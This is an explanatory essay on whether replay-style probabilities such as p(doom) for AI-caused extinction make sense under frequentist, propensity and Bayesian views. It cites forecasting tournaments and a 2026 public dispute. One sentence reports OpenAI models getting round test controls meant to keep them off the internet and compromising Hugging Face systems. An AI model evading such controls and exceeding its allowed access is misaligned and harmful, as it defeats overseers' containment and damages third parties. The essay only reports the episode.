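# Estimating one-off AI risks by imagining many replays of history

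## Estimating a one-off event by imagining it many times

Some forecasters estimate the probability of an event that can happen at most once by imagining that history runs many times and asking in how many runs the event occurs. A forecaster who gives a 10% probability to a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI) may explain that if the world started again from today 100 times, the catastrophe would happen in about 10 of those runs. People use the same method for elections, wars and rocket launches, because a count is easier to picture than a fraction. The method is especially important for AI because researchers and company heads give such probabilities for outcomes as severe as human extinction, and nothing of the kind has happened before.

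A one-off event is one that can happen at most once, such as human extinction caused by AI. A replay is an imagined rerun of history from a stated starting point, in which some things stay as they were and others may turn out differently. The replay frequency, written θ (theta), is the share of replays in which the event occurs. If the event occurs in 10 of 100 replays, θ = 0.1.

Suppose an urn holds 10 red balls and 90 white ones, and you repeatedly draw a ball, put it back and shake the urn. Over a long series, about one draw in ten will be red, so "10 in 100" describes something people can do without having to imagine much. Tomorrow happens only once, but a weather forecast can still be compared with real days. Many days have had similar pressure, wind and humidity, and the forecaster will announce the same figure on many more. In *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*,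 the data scientist Steven Stern (2023) doubts that a forecaster who gives a 1 in 6 chance of rain has a large collection of "tomorrows" in mind. Stern's test is to gather the days on which the forecaster gave that figure and see whether it rained on about one in six of them.

Human extinction has never happened, so there are no past cases to count, and nobody would be left afterwards to score the forecast or wait for a second case. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), a survey of ways to put numbers on threats to humanity, quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan's complaint that apocalyptic predictions are "not amenable to experimental verification — at least not more than once". If a forecaster says that extinction happens in 10 of 100 replays of history, all 100 replays are imaginary, and it is not obvious what the 10 is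 a count of.

### The public argument of September 2026

For years this puzzle concerned philosophers of probability and a fairly small community of forecasters and AI researchers. In September 2026 it reached a much wider audience. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, resigned and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), publicly backed Coxon and put the probability that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%.

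Axios attributed the uproar partly to a difference in how people inside and outside AI laboratories talk about risk. Inside a laboratory, a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside heard something closer to a head of safety at Boeing announcing, before take-off, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. But an aircraft safety engineer could calculate the odds from past failures and tested parts, while Hubinger had no record of past extinctions to use.

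Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called the figure a hunch expressed as a percentage. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that such numbers are "subjective credences" not based on data, a model or observations, and that researchers can warn the public without them. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports that the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton puts the probability between 10% and 20%, but told CNN that anyone who gives such estimates is making a wild guess.

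People still ask for a number, and in October the mathematician Timothy Gowers gave one reason. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) argues that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million, since 0.1% of eight billion people is eight million. Such calculations require a probability, usually called p(doom), which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines as a subjective probability that AI causes an existentially catastrophic outcome. There is no standard method for calculating it.

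### The basic terms

A chance is a probability that exists in the world regardless of what anyone believes. An atom of radium-226 has a 50% chance of decaying within about 1,600 years, and this was true long before anyone discovered radium. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two can differ. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and covers it with a hand. The coin has landed, so the chance of heads is now either 0 or 1, but an onlooker who has not seen it can reasonably keep a credence of 0.5 in heads. If the person who tossed the coin peeks, their credence becomes 0 or 1 while the onlooker's stays at 0.5, and neither has made a mistake.

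A relative frequency is the share of actual trials in which something happened. If a fair die shows a three on 98 of 600 rolls, the relative frequency of threes is 98/600, or about 0.163, which is close but not equal to the 1/6 chance of rolling a three. A replay frequency is also a share of trials, but the trials are imagined.

A forecaster who cannot repeat an event may instead use a reference class, which is the set of past cases the forecaster treats as similar to it. The base rate is how often the event occurred within that set. Stern gives the example of the French scientist Jean-Marc Salotti, who estimated the odds that an extinction-sized asteroid hits the Earth in the next century. Salotti used the space rocks that have hit the moon as the reference class and arrived at about 1 in 300 million. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of extinction by asteroid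 at 1 in a million. Careful estimates can therefore differ 300-fold even for a hazard with a long physical record.

*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* reports that most competitive forecasters start with reference classes, because looking at real events makes them less likely to be swayed by a neat story. The choice of class is much less obvious for AI than for asteroids. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) collected sets of events that might stand in for extinction or takeover by a superhuman AI, and described the exercise as rough and reliant on a number of subjective judgment calls.

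Calibration is how well stated probabilities match outcomes. A forecaster who gives a 20% probability of rain on 50 days is well calibrated at that level if it rains on about 10 of them. A single forecast cannot be well or badly calibrated in this sense.

A superforecaster is a generalist with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. A typical one might have answered hundreds of questions, such as whether a ceasefire will hold until June or whether a central bank will raise interest rates by autumn, and been much more accurate than most other people who answered them. A domain expert is a specialist in the subject of the forecast, here usually AI or AI risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that domain experts are much more pessimistic than superforecasters about long-run threats from AI.

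### Extinction, catastrophe and existential catastrophe

Two people who disagree about the probability of "doom" may be answering different questions. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 169 forecasters. Hadshar, writing with the institute, defines the two events it asked them about. A catastrophe is the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and an extinction is a fall in the human population to below 5,000. The median AI expert gave a 12% probability to an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 and 3% to an AI-caused extinction by then, a fourfold difference that comes entirely from how the event is defined.

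Ord uses a broader term, existential catastrophe, for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, but also futures in which people survive and can never recover what they lost. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three such endings: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people live on, perhaps in comfort, but have lost for good any real influence over where civilisation is heading. A disaster from which humanity recovers is not an existential catastrophe, however many people it kills.

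A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, as an article in Scientific American points out. By the XPT's definitions, this would be a catastrophe but not an extinction, because more than 5,000 people would survive. Whether it would be an existential catastrophe depends on how far the survivors' descendants recover. A later study by the institute counted either extinction or "unrecoverable collapse" as an existential catastrophe. According to Jhrosenberg, a member of the team, unrecoverable collapse means that world output stays below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars), or the population below one million, for at least a million continuous years, beginning before 2100. If the survivors' descendants rebuilt cities and repopulated the continents within a few thousand years, the plague would not meet this definition.

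Publicly quoted estimates cover a mix of these events. Hubinger's 10% was for the death of all humans, and Gowers uses "x-risk" to mean only extinction by AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could describe many futures where billions of people are alive. Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability that AI causes human extinction. Her table of p(doom) values nevertheless lists Amodei at 10–25% beside people who did mean extinction, so its rows aren't all estimates of the same event.

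### What a replay must specify

The event is only one of the things a forecaster has to settle before a count of replays means anything. There are four in all:

- the starting date, from which every replay runs forward;
- what the forecaster holds fixed from one replay to the next;
- what the forecaster allows to vary;
- what counts as the event, including the deadline for it.

Sienicki and Sienicki similarly require anyone who gives a numerical estimate of AI risk to state the endpoint, the time horizon, the deployment setting, and the assumptions about how events could unfold.

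Each replay includes everything that had happened by its starting date. The XPT's forecasters stopped updating on 31 October 2022, so their replays begin a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hubinger's begin in September 2026. Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* describes an episode two months earlier in which OpenAI models got round the controls that should have kept them off the internet during a test and compromised parts of the AI company Hugging Face's systems. Two forecasters with the same beliefs about how AI works could therefore report different figures because their replays start on different dates.

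Choosing what to hold fixed is harder, particularly for human effort. Beard and colleagues generally assume "business as usual", meaning that people keep working against a risk about as hard as they did when it was assessed. They suspect that this overstates most risks because it leaves out future inventions and laws. The September argument shows how such a condition can be added without notice. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, summarised Hubinger's figure as the risk "without proper safeguards", but Hubinger's sentence about the next decade included no such condition. More of the 100 replays should end badly if safeguards stay poor in all of them than if governments and companies may improve them in some.

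A forecaster also has to decide what may vary between replays. When a die is thrown repeatedly, its shape stays the same and the throw differs. For AI, the things that vary might include which company leads, whether governments sign a treaty, and when machines match people at most work. Researchers at the institute tested the effect of timing when they surveyed the XPT's forecasters after the tournament. The superforecasters who replied gave a median probability of 0.225% to AI-caused extinction by 2100. When told to assume that artificial general intelligence (roughly, cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour) arrives by 2070, they gave a median of 1%, as Hadshar reports. The first question counts all the replays, including those in which such AI arrives after 2070 or never. The second counts only those in which it arrives by 2070. If a forecaster lets nothing vary, 100 replays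 are 100 identical copies of one history, and the event occurs in all of them or in none.

The deadline is part of the definition of the event, and people easily lose track of it. Hubinger spoke of the next decade, which runs to 2036. Shendruk quotes the sentence correctly but a few lines later restates it as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030", a much stronger claim. Longer periods can change a forecast greatly. In the institute's later study, a group of forecasters sceptical about AI risk put the probability of disaster by 2100 at 0.1%. The same group gave 30% to a wider set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, as Rodriguez and Harris (2024) report in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. That wider set included extinction and cases in which AI at least halves the population and greatly reduces human wellbeing.

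Suppose a forecaster has settled all four points and answers "10 in 100". A frequentist takes this as a claim about how often the event happens in a series of real cases, and asks what those cases are. A Bayesian takes it as a credence of 0.1 and treats the replays as a way to picture it. Someone who relies on reference classes takes it as a base rate taken from similar past events. A sceptic takes it as a guess and sees no reason to prefer it to many other numbers.

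## The frequentist view: a probability needs repeated cases

Frequentists hold that a probability is the share of cases in which something happens over a long run of similar trials. On this view, a person who gives a 1/6 probability to rolling a six is predicting the share of sixes in a long series of rolls. If 1,400 of 6,000 rolls come up six, instead of about 1,000, the figure is wrong for that die, however confident the person was. Two people who disagree about the probability can keep rolling until the results support one of their estimates.

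The mathematician Richard von Mises developed the frequentist view in detail from 1919 onwards. *Why Read "Probability, Statistics and Truth" by Richard von Mises Now* (Yap, 2022) explains that he treated probability as a natural science, in which researchers collect observations, find regularities in them and check their predictions against experiment. Yap thinks people should measure most important probabilities as well as they can, as they do the length of a pipe, rather than assign them. In *Probability, Statistics and Truth*, von Mises argues that only the frequency definition connects the theorems of probability with real events. Without it, a theorem about long runs of dice is arithmetic about combinations of numbers and implies nothing about how a die will land.

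Measurement can also correct what seems obvious. Most people give each side of a coin a probability of 1/2 because the sides look alike. In 2007 the statistician Persi Diaconis and two colleagues argued, from the physics of a toss and from many trials, that a coin lands on the side it started on about 51% of the time. Thinking about the coin's symmetry alone would not reveal this bias, and it is so small that showing it takes roughly a quarter of a million tosses, according to *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations* (Steeger, 2022).

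### First the series, then the probability

Von Mises based probability on what he called a collective, an endless series of observations in which the share of each result settles towards a fixed value. That value must also stay the same in any part of the series picked out by a rule fixed in advance, such as every second toss or every toss that follows tails. If a coin landed heads, tails, heads, tails for ever, the share of heads would settle towards 1/2, but the tosses would not form a collective, because a gambler could bet on heads at every odd-numbered toss and always win.

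Von Mises held that a probability belongs to a series of events, not to any single event in it. In his example, 11 in every 1,000 men whom insurers had examined and accepted at the normal premium before the age of forty died in their forty-first year. An insurer can use this figure to set premiums because it will pay out on about 11 policies in 1,000, whoever dies. But von Mises considered it "utter nonsense" to say that Mr X, a forty-year-old in this group, has a probability of 0.011 of dying within the year. Mr X also belongs to a larger group that includes similar women and, if he is married, to a smaller group of married men. Those groups have their own death rates, and nothing about Mr X determines which rate is his.

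Some questions don't belong to any series of repeated cases. In his 1940 address *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, von Mises refused to apply the mathematics of probability to whether Napoleon lived or was only a myth about the sun. He didn't mind people calling such things "probable" in conversation. People also use "energy" in ways unrelated to physics, and physicists don't change their definition to match.

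The question of whether AI will cause human extinction is more like the one about Napoleon than the one about Mr X. Actuaries have death records for thousands of men like Mr X, but nobody has records of a thousand civilisations that built advanced AI. A frequentist therefore objects to putting a probability on humanity's fate, but accepts probabilities for things that repeat, such as how often an AI system fails a task when a company runs it 10,000 times.

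### Finite and hypothetical frequentism

Some frequentists count only cases that really happen. Hájek (2010), in *Mises redux-redux*, calls this finite frequentism. On this view, the probability of an attribute A in a finite reference class B is the number of Bs that actually have A divided by the total number of Bs. If a coin lands heads in 493 of the 1,000 tosses ever made with it, its probability of heads is exactly 0.493.

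This definition gives strange results when there are few cases. If someone tosses a coin 11 times, the probability of heads cannot be 1/2, because no whole number is half of 11. If someone tosses a new coin once and then melts it, the probability of heads is either 0 or 1. Humanity's future with AI also happens only once. By this definition, the probability of extinction is 1 if people die out and 0 if they don't, so a forecaster who gives 10% is certain to be wrong.

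Hypothetical frequentists avoid this by adding imaginary cases. As Steeger states the view, the probability of A in a reference class B is p if and only if the share of As among the Bs would have p as its limit if there were infinitely many Bs. A limit is a value that the share gets as close to as you like, and stays close to, as the number of trials grows. Suppose the share of heads is 0.47 after 100 tosses, 0.503 after 10,000 and 0.4998 after 1,000,000, and its gap from 0.5 keeps shrinking towards zero. The limit, and therefore the probability, is 0.5. The melted coin can therefore have a probability of 1/2 of landing heads, provided that an endless series of tosses would have had that limit.

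A forecaster who imagines replays of history applies the same idea to histories instead of coins. The reference class B is the set of histories that run forward from the starting date. The attribute A is the event, such as extinction caused by AI before the deadline. The replay frequency θ is the limiting share of replays in which the event occurs.

Forecasters usually speak of 100 replays rather than infinitely many, but 100 are too few to determine θ. If θ were 0.1 and someone ran many batches of 100 independent replays, only about 13% of the batches would contain exactly 10 disasters, and about 97% would contain between 4 and 16. So "10 in 100" must describe a much longer series, scaled down to a size that people can picture.

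Some statisticians have treated the weather in the same way. A model of the world's weather might include a correlation between the temperatures in Greenwich and New York at noon on 24 September 2020, which happens only once. Dawid (2018), in *On Individual Risk*, describes people who interpret that correlation as an average over independent repetitions of the whole past and future of the Earth's weather. Dawid finds the idea "closer to science fiction than to real science", because we can observe only one universe.

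### Hájek's arguments against endless runs

The philosopher Alan Hájek has criticized finite frequentism and has also made fifteen arguments against hypothetical frequentism. Steeger sets out and answers these fifteen arguments. Hájek's examples are mostly coins and atoms, but several of the arguments are even more of a problem for replays of history.

One argument is that an endless run is too unlike our world for us to learn anything about our world from it. To give a probability to the decay of a radium atom, a hypothetical frequentist must imagine infinitely many radium atoms, although the universe contains only about 10^80 atoms in total. For a coin toss, the frequentist must imagine a coin that never wears out. People can often judge what would have happened if things had been slightly different. Someone who missed a bus by a minute can be fairly sure that leaving ten minutes earlier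 would have been enough, because almost everything else would have stayed the same. But we can't work out what a universe with endless matter would be like from what we know about buses, coins or atoms.

Each replay of AI development would need its own Earth, with eight billion people, the same companies and chip factories, and the same half-trained models on the same date. Frequentists sometimes add that the trials must start from identical conditions, but Hájek doubts that anyone can imagine this even for a series of exploding stars. An endless series of coin tosses at least extends something people have done many times, but nobody has replayed AI development even once.

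Von Mises answered the general worry about infinity with an analogy to geometry. Every straight line that anyone has drawn is finite, yet geometers reason about infinite lines, and their results work for real fields and buildings. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey rejects this reply in *Mises redux*, written in 1977 (Jeffrey 1992). By then mathematicians had worked out how to define an irregular sequence precisely, a technical problem that had held up von Mises's programme for decades. Jeffrey thought that this left the real difficulty untouched. Processes such as coin tossing come to an end, and he called it a "metaphysical conceit" to treat one as if it were the endless sequence it would have produced.

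Jeffrey also argued that there are no facts about what the imaginary trials would show. Suppose someone tosses a coin nine times and then stops. Jeffrey, writing when astronomers counted nine planets, compared asking how the tenth toss would have landed to asking for the mass of the tenth planet. When a coin has landed under someone's hand, there is a fact that an onlooker doesn't know, but the tenth toss never happened, so there is no fact about how it would have landed. Hájek adds that if the toss would definitely have landed heads, its outcome was never a matter of chance.

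Suppose that in the 37th of 100 imagined replays, a laboratory trains a powerful system in 2031. No amount of research could show whether that system turns against its makers, because there is no 37th history to investigate. A forecaster can make up an answer, but then the count of disasters depends on what the forecaster made up.

The overall share of results is no more settled in advance than any single result, although a frequentist might say that only the share matters and that it can be definite even if no single result is. A fair coin could land heads for ever, however improbable that is. It could also land heads once and tails once, then heads twice and tails twice, then four times each, with the runs continuing to double in length. The share of heads would then swing between about 1/2 and 2/3 for ever. Hájek points out that nothing about a fair coin rules these sequences out. To say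 which share a set of replays would have, a forecaster needs some reason to expect one share over another, and that reason cannot be the share itself.

Another problem is that the limiting frequency can depend on the order of the trials. Hájek imagines someone tossing a coin on a train that moves back and forth along a track. In order of time, the tosses go heads, heads, tails, and repeat this pattern forever, so the limiting frequency of heads is 2/3. But the same results alternate between heads and tails when ordered from west to east along the track, so the limiting frequency is 1/2.

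To see how both can be true, number the places along the track and suppose that the coin lands heads at every odd number and tails at every even one. The train visits them in the order 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, 13, 15, 8 and so on, always making two tosses at new places further east and then going back for one that it skipped. It eventually reaches every place, so both orders include the same tosses. The share of heads in the first 12 tosses is 8/12 however they are sorted, because sorting can change the share only in an endless series.

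For a coin, a frequentist can insist on calculating the limiting frequency in the order the tosses happened. Replays have no such order, because none comes before or after another. Suppose that infinitely many replays end in extinction and infinitely many do not. If we list nine survivals after each extinction, the frequency of extinction approaches 0.1, but if we list 99, it approaches 0.01. Both lists include every replay exactly once, and nothing about the replays makes either list the correct one.

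### Steeger's reply: limits as approximations

Steeger thinks these arguments defeat one use of infinite sequences but not another, a distinction that comes from the philosopher John Norton. For example, as a ball of radius 1 is stretched into a longer and longer cigar, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36, which is an excellent approximation for any very long cigar. The cigar seems to be turning into an infinitely long cylinder, but stretching a finite cylinder into that same infinite one gives a ratio of 2. The limit of the cigars' ratios therefore describes long cigars well, even though the infinite cylinder is a bad guide to them.

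Steeger treats probability in the same way. In some real, finite series, the share of a given result is roughly stable. A limit is a convenient way to describe that share, to within a stated tolerance. If a coin lands heads 5,030 times in 10,000, then 1/2 is a good description with a tolerance of 0.05, and using it doesn't require believing that the coin could be tossed forever.

This answers each of the objections above. Physicists describe gases with equations that hold exactly only in an infinite limit, without claiming that any gas is infinitely large. Many endless sequences have the limit 1/2, some with heads at the tenth toss and some with tails, and a frequentist can pick any of them because only the limit matters. The train example shows that infinite sequences have a property that finite ones lack, which Steeger takes as a reason not to treat infinite sequences as models of real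 tosses. That property doesn't affect the real share, which is the same in any order.

The drawback is that an event gets a probability only if there is a roughly stable share of cases to describe. Steeger intends the account to cover only the objective probabilities that appear in science, and leaves a person's confidence that it will rain tomorrow, or a jury's confidence in a defendant's guilt, to other theories. With a single event, the real share is 0 or 1. Suppose a forecaster says that θ is 0.1 and extinction then happens. The figure is off by 0.9, so it fits only if the tolerance is at least that wide. But a tolerance of 0.9 would allow any figure from 0.1 to 0.9 whatever happened, so the forecast would be almost uninformative.

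Steeger leaves some room for imaginary trials, provided their number is finite. It is reasonable to believe that if the coin destroyed after one toss had instead been tossed many times, about half the tosses would have been heads. Physicists reason similarly when they work out the properties of one container of gas by imagining many others like it.

Steeger's allowance helps much more with rare events of a familiar kind than with events of a new kind, such as extinction caused by AI. People believe what they do about the destroyed coin because they have tossed millions of other coins and understand why a symmetrical disc lands as it does. Physicists have tested their predictions on many real gases. A forecaster who imagines 10,000 replays of AI development has no other histories to learn from and no theory for predicting how often such histories end in extinction.

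### Can a single event have a chance?

Another way to defend the replay number is to give up the idea that probability is a frequency. Hájek complains that hypothetical frequentists explain things backwards. Half of a coin's tosses would be heads because of its shape and the way people toss it, and that frequency is not what makes the probability 1/2.

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed a theory along these lines in 1959. Suppose a loaded die shows six on a quarter of its rolls, and someone adds a few rolls of a fair die to a long series of them. The share of sixes in the whole series is still about 1/4, but the probability of a six on each of the fair die's rolls is surely 1/6. Popper concluded that the probability depends on the physical set-up behind each roll. He called this probability a propensity, meaning the set-up's tendency to produce a certain outcome. A set-up can have a tendency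 even if it operates only once, so a propensity is a kind of single-case chance.

If Popper is right, the world in December 2026 may have a real tendency to produce extinction through AI. A forecaster who says "10 in 100" could then be right or wrong about the strength of that tendency, and the replays would only be a way to picture it.

In *Twenty-One Arguments Against Propensity Analyses of Probability* (2004), the philosopher Antony Eagle argues that propensity theories either fail to explain what probability is or explain it in a way that is no use to science or to people deciding how confident to be. One of the objections, due to the philosopher Paul Humphreys, concerns the probability of an earlier event given a later one. The ordinary rules of probability let us ask how probable it is that a laboratory released a flawed system in 2030, given that a disaster happened in 2040. But a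 disaster in 2040 has no tendency to make anything happen in 2030. Some ordinary probabilities are therefore not propensities, and it is unclear why propensities should obey the same rules.

The other main difficulty is finding out how strong a propensity is. If a propensity of 0.1 means a tendency to produce the outcome in a tenth of repeated trials, the theory leads back to the endless runs it was meant to replace. If it means a tendency in this one case only, no observation can measure it. Physicists know the chance that a radium atom will decay because they have watched vast numbers of radium atoms, all with the same chance. But in later work Popper accepted that a propensity depends on the entire physical situation. The state of the whole world in December 2026 occurs only once, so there is nothing to compare it with. And if the laws of nature already settle what will happen, the chance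 of extinction is 0 or 1, as it is for a coin that has already landed.

### The verdict on AI extinction

For a frequentist, the share of replays in which AI causes human extinction describes nothing that anyone could observe. Three forecasters might put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.1%, 10% and 60%. If people are extinct by then, nobody will be left to check the forecasts. If people are still alive in 2101, all three can say that the outcome was compatible with their figure, and they cannot rerun the century, as they could reroll a die, to see who was closest.

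A frequentist can still believe that AI is dangerous. Someone who refuses to give Mr X a personal probability of death may well tell him to see a doctor, and an engineer can refuse to sign off a new design without estimating how often it would fail. Arguments about how AI might escape human control, and evidence from tests of particular systems, can be good or bad without a percentage. But the frequentist rejects the step from those arguments to "10 in 100", which implies that someone has counted cases.

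Dawid allows the replays a more modest use, helping people grasp a risk. A website can show a grid of symbols for a person's "possible futures", with red symbols for the futures in which the event occurs and green for the others. The grid can help even if nobody believes the futures exist. But whoever draws it has to know how many symbols to colour red, and imagining the futures does not provide that number.

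## The Bayesian view: the replay count expresses a degree of belief

A forecaster who draws a grid of 100 possible futures has to choose how many to colour red to show the event happening. Bayesians think this number should depend on how confident the forecaster is that the event will happen, so "10 in 100" means a credence of 0.1. Two forecasters can give different figures without either having miscounted, because there are no actual replays to count.

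In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, Lin describes two conditions that most Bayesians still put on credences. If exactly one of a set of outcomes must happen, a person's credences in those outcomes should add up to 1. When new evidence rules out some possibilities, the person should drop their credence in those to zero and scale up the rest in proportion.

Replays make it easy to picture how a forecaster should update on new evidence. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 in 10 of 100 replays. The major powers sign a treaty on AI by 2030 in 40 of the replays, and 2 of those 40 end in catastrophe. If 2030 passes without a treaty, the forecaster discards those 40 replays. The other 8 catastrophes are among the 60 that remain, so the credence rises from 10% to about 13%.

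### Betting prices

In the 1920s the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti separately worked out how to use bets to measure credences, or degrees of belief. Ramsey thought the strength of a belief shows in what a person is prepared to do because of it. Someone who walks to the station, for example, is in effect betting that a train will run. De Finetti turned the idea into a definition. If a ticket pays 1 when an event happens and nothing otherwise, a person's credence in the event is the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket. They have reason to name that price accurately, because they may have to buy at a price that is too high or sell at one that is too low.

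Prices like these can guarantee a loss unless the price of a bet on A and the price of a bet against A add up to 1. Suppose someone pays 0.30 for a ticket worth 1 if A happens, and 0.80 for a ticket worth 1 if A does not happen. They have spent 1.10 and exactly one ticket will pay, so they lose 0.10 either way. If their prices were 0.30 and 0.60, a bookmaker could buy both tickets from them for 0.90 and collect 1, and they would again lose 0.10.

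More complicated forecasts can also lead to a guaranteed loss. Suppose a forecaster gives 3% to AI causing extinction this century, 9% to AI causing a catastrophe that people survive, and 20% to one or the other. The forecaster would buy a ticket on "one or the other" for 0.20 and sell the two separate tickets for 0.03 and 0.09. They must pay out any winnings from the first ticket on the others, so they lose 0.08 whatever happens.

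A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss, and credences are coherent if nobody can make a Dutch book against them. Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, stresses that the argument needs two theorems. One is that anybody whose betting prices break the rules of probability is open to a Dutch book. The other, which John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved separately in 1955, is that anybody whose prices obey the rules is not. Without the second theorem, the threat of a sure loss would be no reason to obey the rules, because people who obey them might face it too.

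Bets are an awkward way to measure confidence in human extinction because no one would be alive to enjoy the winnings. Hájek recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) that a man in Britain bet on the end of the world during the solar eclipse of August 1999 and stood to win a million pounds. Someone who is 60% confident of extinction might sensibly refuse to pay a penny for such a bet. Bets can misrepresent confidence even with ordinary events, since a person who needs bus fare home may gamble at terrible odds to get it, and a person who dislikes gambling may turn down every offer.

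Bayesians reply that a credence corresponds to the price a person regards as fair, whether or not they would place the bet. The bookmaker matters little to the argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Ramsey mentioned the sure loss only in passing. The fault in incoherent credences is that the person values the same thing in two ways. A ticket that pays 1 if A happens and a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't are together worth exactly 1, so someone who regards 0.30 and 0.80 as their fair prices values a certain 1 at 1.10. This reply assumes that two bets together are worth the sum of their separate values, which some philosophers reject.

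Another argument for the same rule doesn't involve betting. We can score each credence by the square of its distance from the truth, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and add up the scores. With credences of 0.30 in A and 0.80 in not-A, the total is 1.13 if A happens and 0.13 if it doesn't. With 0.25 and 0.75, the totals are 1.125 and 0.125. The second pair is slightly more accurate whatever happens, so nobody who wants to be accurate has a reason to keep the first. The philosopher James Joyce developed a general argument of this kind in 1998. It applies to extinction as well as to elections, because nobody has to be around to collect winnings.

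### An urn as a measuring device

Few people can say straight away whether their confidence in something is 4% or 10%. It is easier to judge which of two events is more probable. A forecaster can therefore imagine an urn of 100 balls, some of them marked, and compare the event they are forecasting with drawing a marked ball at random.

Suppose the event is extinction caused by AI before 2100. If 50 of the 100 balls are marked, the forecaster is more confident of drawing a marked ball than of extinction. If only one is marked, the forecaster is more confident of extinction. The forecaster then tries 20 marked balls, which still seems too many, and 5, which seems too few. If drawing a marked ball and extinction seem equally probable when 10 balls are marked, the forecaster's credence in extinction is 0.1.

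The comparison works because the balls are alike. Nobody has a reason to expect one rather than another, so each ball accounts for a hundredth of the forecaster's confidence. Replays can likewise stand for 100 equal shares of confidence, 10 of which the forecaster gives to the event. The replays don't have to exist, and the forecaster doesn't have to find out how any of them ends, so Jeffrey's complaint that there are no facts about trials that never took place is no longer a problem. The order of the replays doesn't matter either, since there are only 100 of them.

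An urn of 100 balls is too coarse for small probabilities. The probability that a fair coin lands heads eight times in a row is 1 in 256, or about 0.4%. With 100 balls, a forecaster has to mark either none, which would mean the event is impossible, or one, which would mean a probability of 1%, more than twice the correct value. The superforecasters' median of 0.225% for extinction caused by AI corresponds to 9 marked balls in an urn of 4,000.

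People find such small numbers hard to judge, and one way to test them is to imagine a long series of bets. In an earlier essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander imagined winning a little money for every true statement made with extreme confidence and losing $1 million for every false one. Most people would happily bet on those terms that the sun will rise in the east tomorrow, but they should be more hesitant to bet on the course of AI over the next century.

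Some forecasters will find no single number of marked balls that makes drawing one seem as probable as the event. They may be sure that 3 is too few and 30 too many, but unable to choose a number between 5 and 20. Some Bayesians accept a range, while others want a single number. A forecaster can also be unsure of the replay frequency θ, in which case the credence is an average of the values θ might have.

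The urn measures the forecaster's confidence but can't improve it, so someone who has misunderstood how AI systems work will get an accurate measurement of a credence based on that misunderstanding.

### Scott Alexander's defence

The best-known popular argument for assigning probabilities to one-off events is Alexander's 2024 essay *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Its examples include whether people will land on Mars before 2050 and whether AI will destroy humanity this century.

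Alexander first argues that numbers are clearer than words. Suppose a team of experts studies the plans for a Mars landing and concludes that a landing by 2050 is "very unlikely." The same phrase fits reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then, though Andromeda would require new physics and Pluto might not. The team could invent more phrases, but everyone would have to learn what each one meant. "About 5%" is simpler, and a space agency might make different plans for 5% than for 25%. Alexander rejects the objection that such figures are falsely precise, because when superforecasters say 23%, the event happens closer to 23% of the time than 20%.

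This is a good argument for using numbers to communicate an opinion, but it doesn't show that the opinion is a good one. The evidence about 23% comes from questions whose answers people later learned. The statistician William Briggs, replying to Alexander in *Probability Is Not Frequentist, Nor Math, Nor Real, Nor Subjective*, adds that people never put numbers on most of the probabilities they use in ordinary life. Hinton could call extinction a serious possibility in public without giving a range of 10% to 20%, but listeners would then want to know whether "serious" meant 1% or 50%.

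Alexander's next claim is that a probability need not report how much a person knows. Alexander gives three examples:

- a coin that you know is fair;
- a coin that you suspect is biased, though you don't know towards which side;
- some unknown process, perhaps a roulette wheel or an election, whose results Alexander has divided into two groups and arbitrarily named "heads" and "tails", without telling you which is which.

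The probability of heads is 50% for both a fair coin and an unknown process, although you know much more about the coin. Alexander compares this with asking whether God exists. A philosopher who has spent a lifetime on the question and a teenager who has thought about it for two seconds may both answer "I'm not sure", and you can ask them separately how much thought went into the answer.

Briggs agrees that probability doesn't measure the strength of evidence. One person might give a candidate a 1/2 chance of winning an election after studying county polls and population trends, while another gives the same number just from knowing that there are two candidates. But the difference matters when new evidence arrives. After a coin lands heads ten times in a row, someone who knows it is fair should still give the next toss a 50% chance of heads. Someone who began by treating every degree of bias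 as equally probable should say 11/12, or about 92%, by Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule. Both would have said 50% before the first toss, so a listener who heard only that number couldn't tell which of them was speaking. Hubinger's 10% caused a similar confusion in September 2026.

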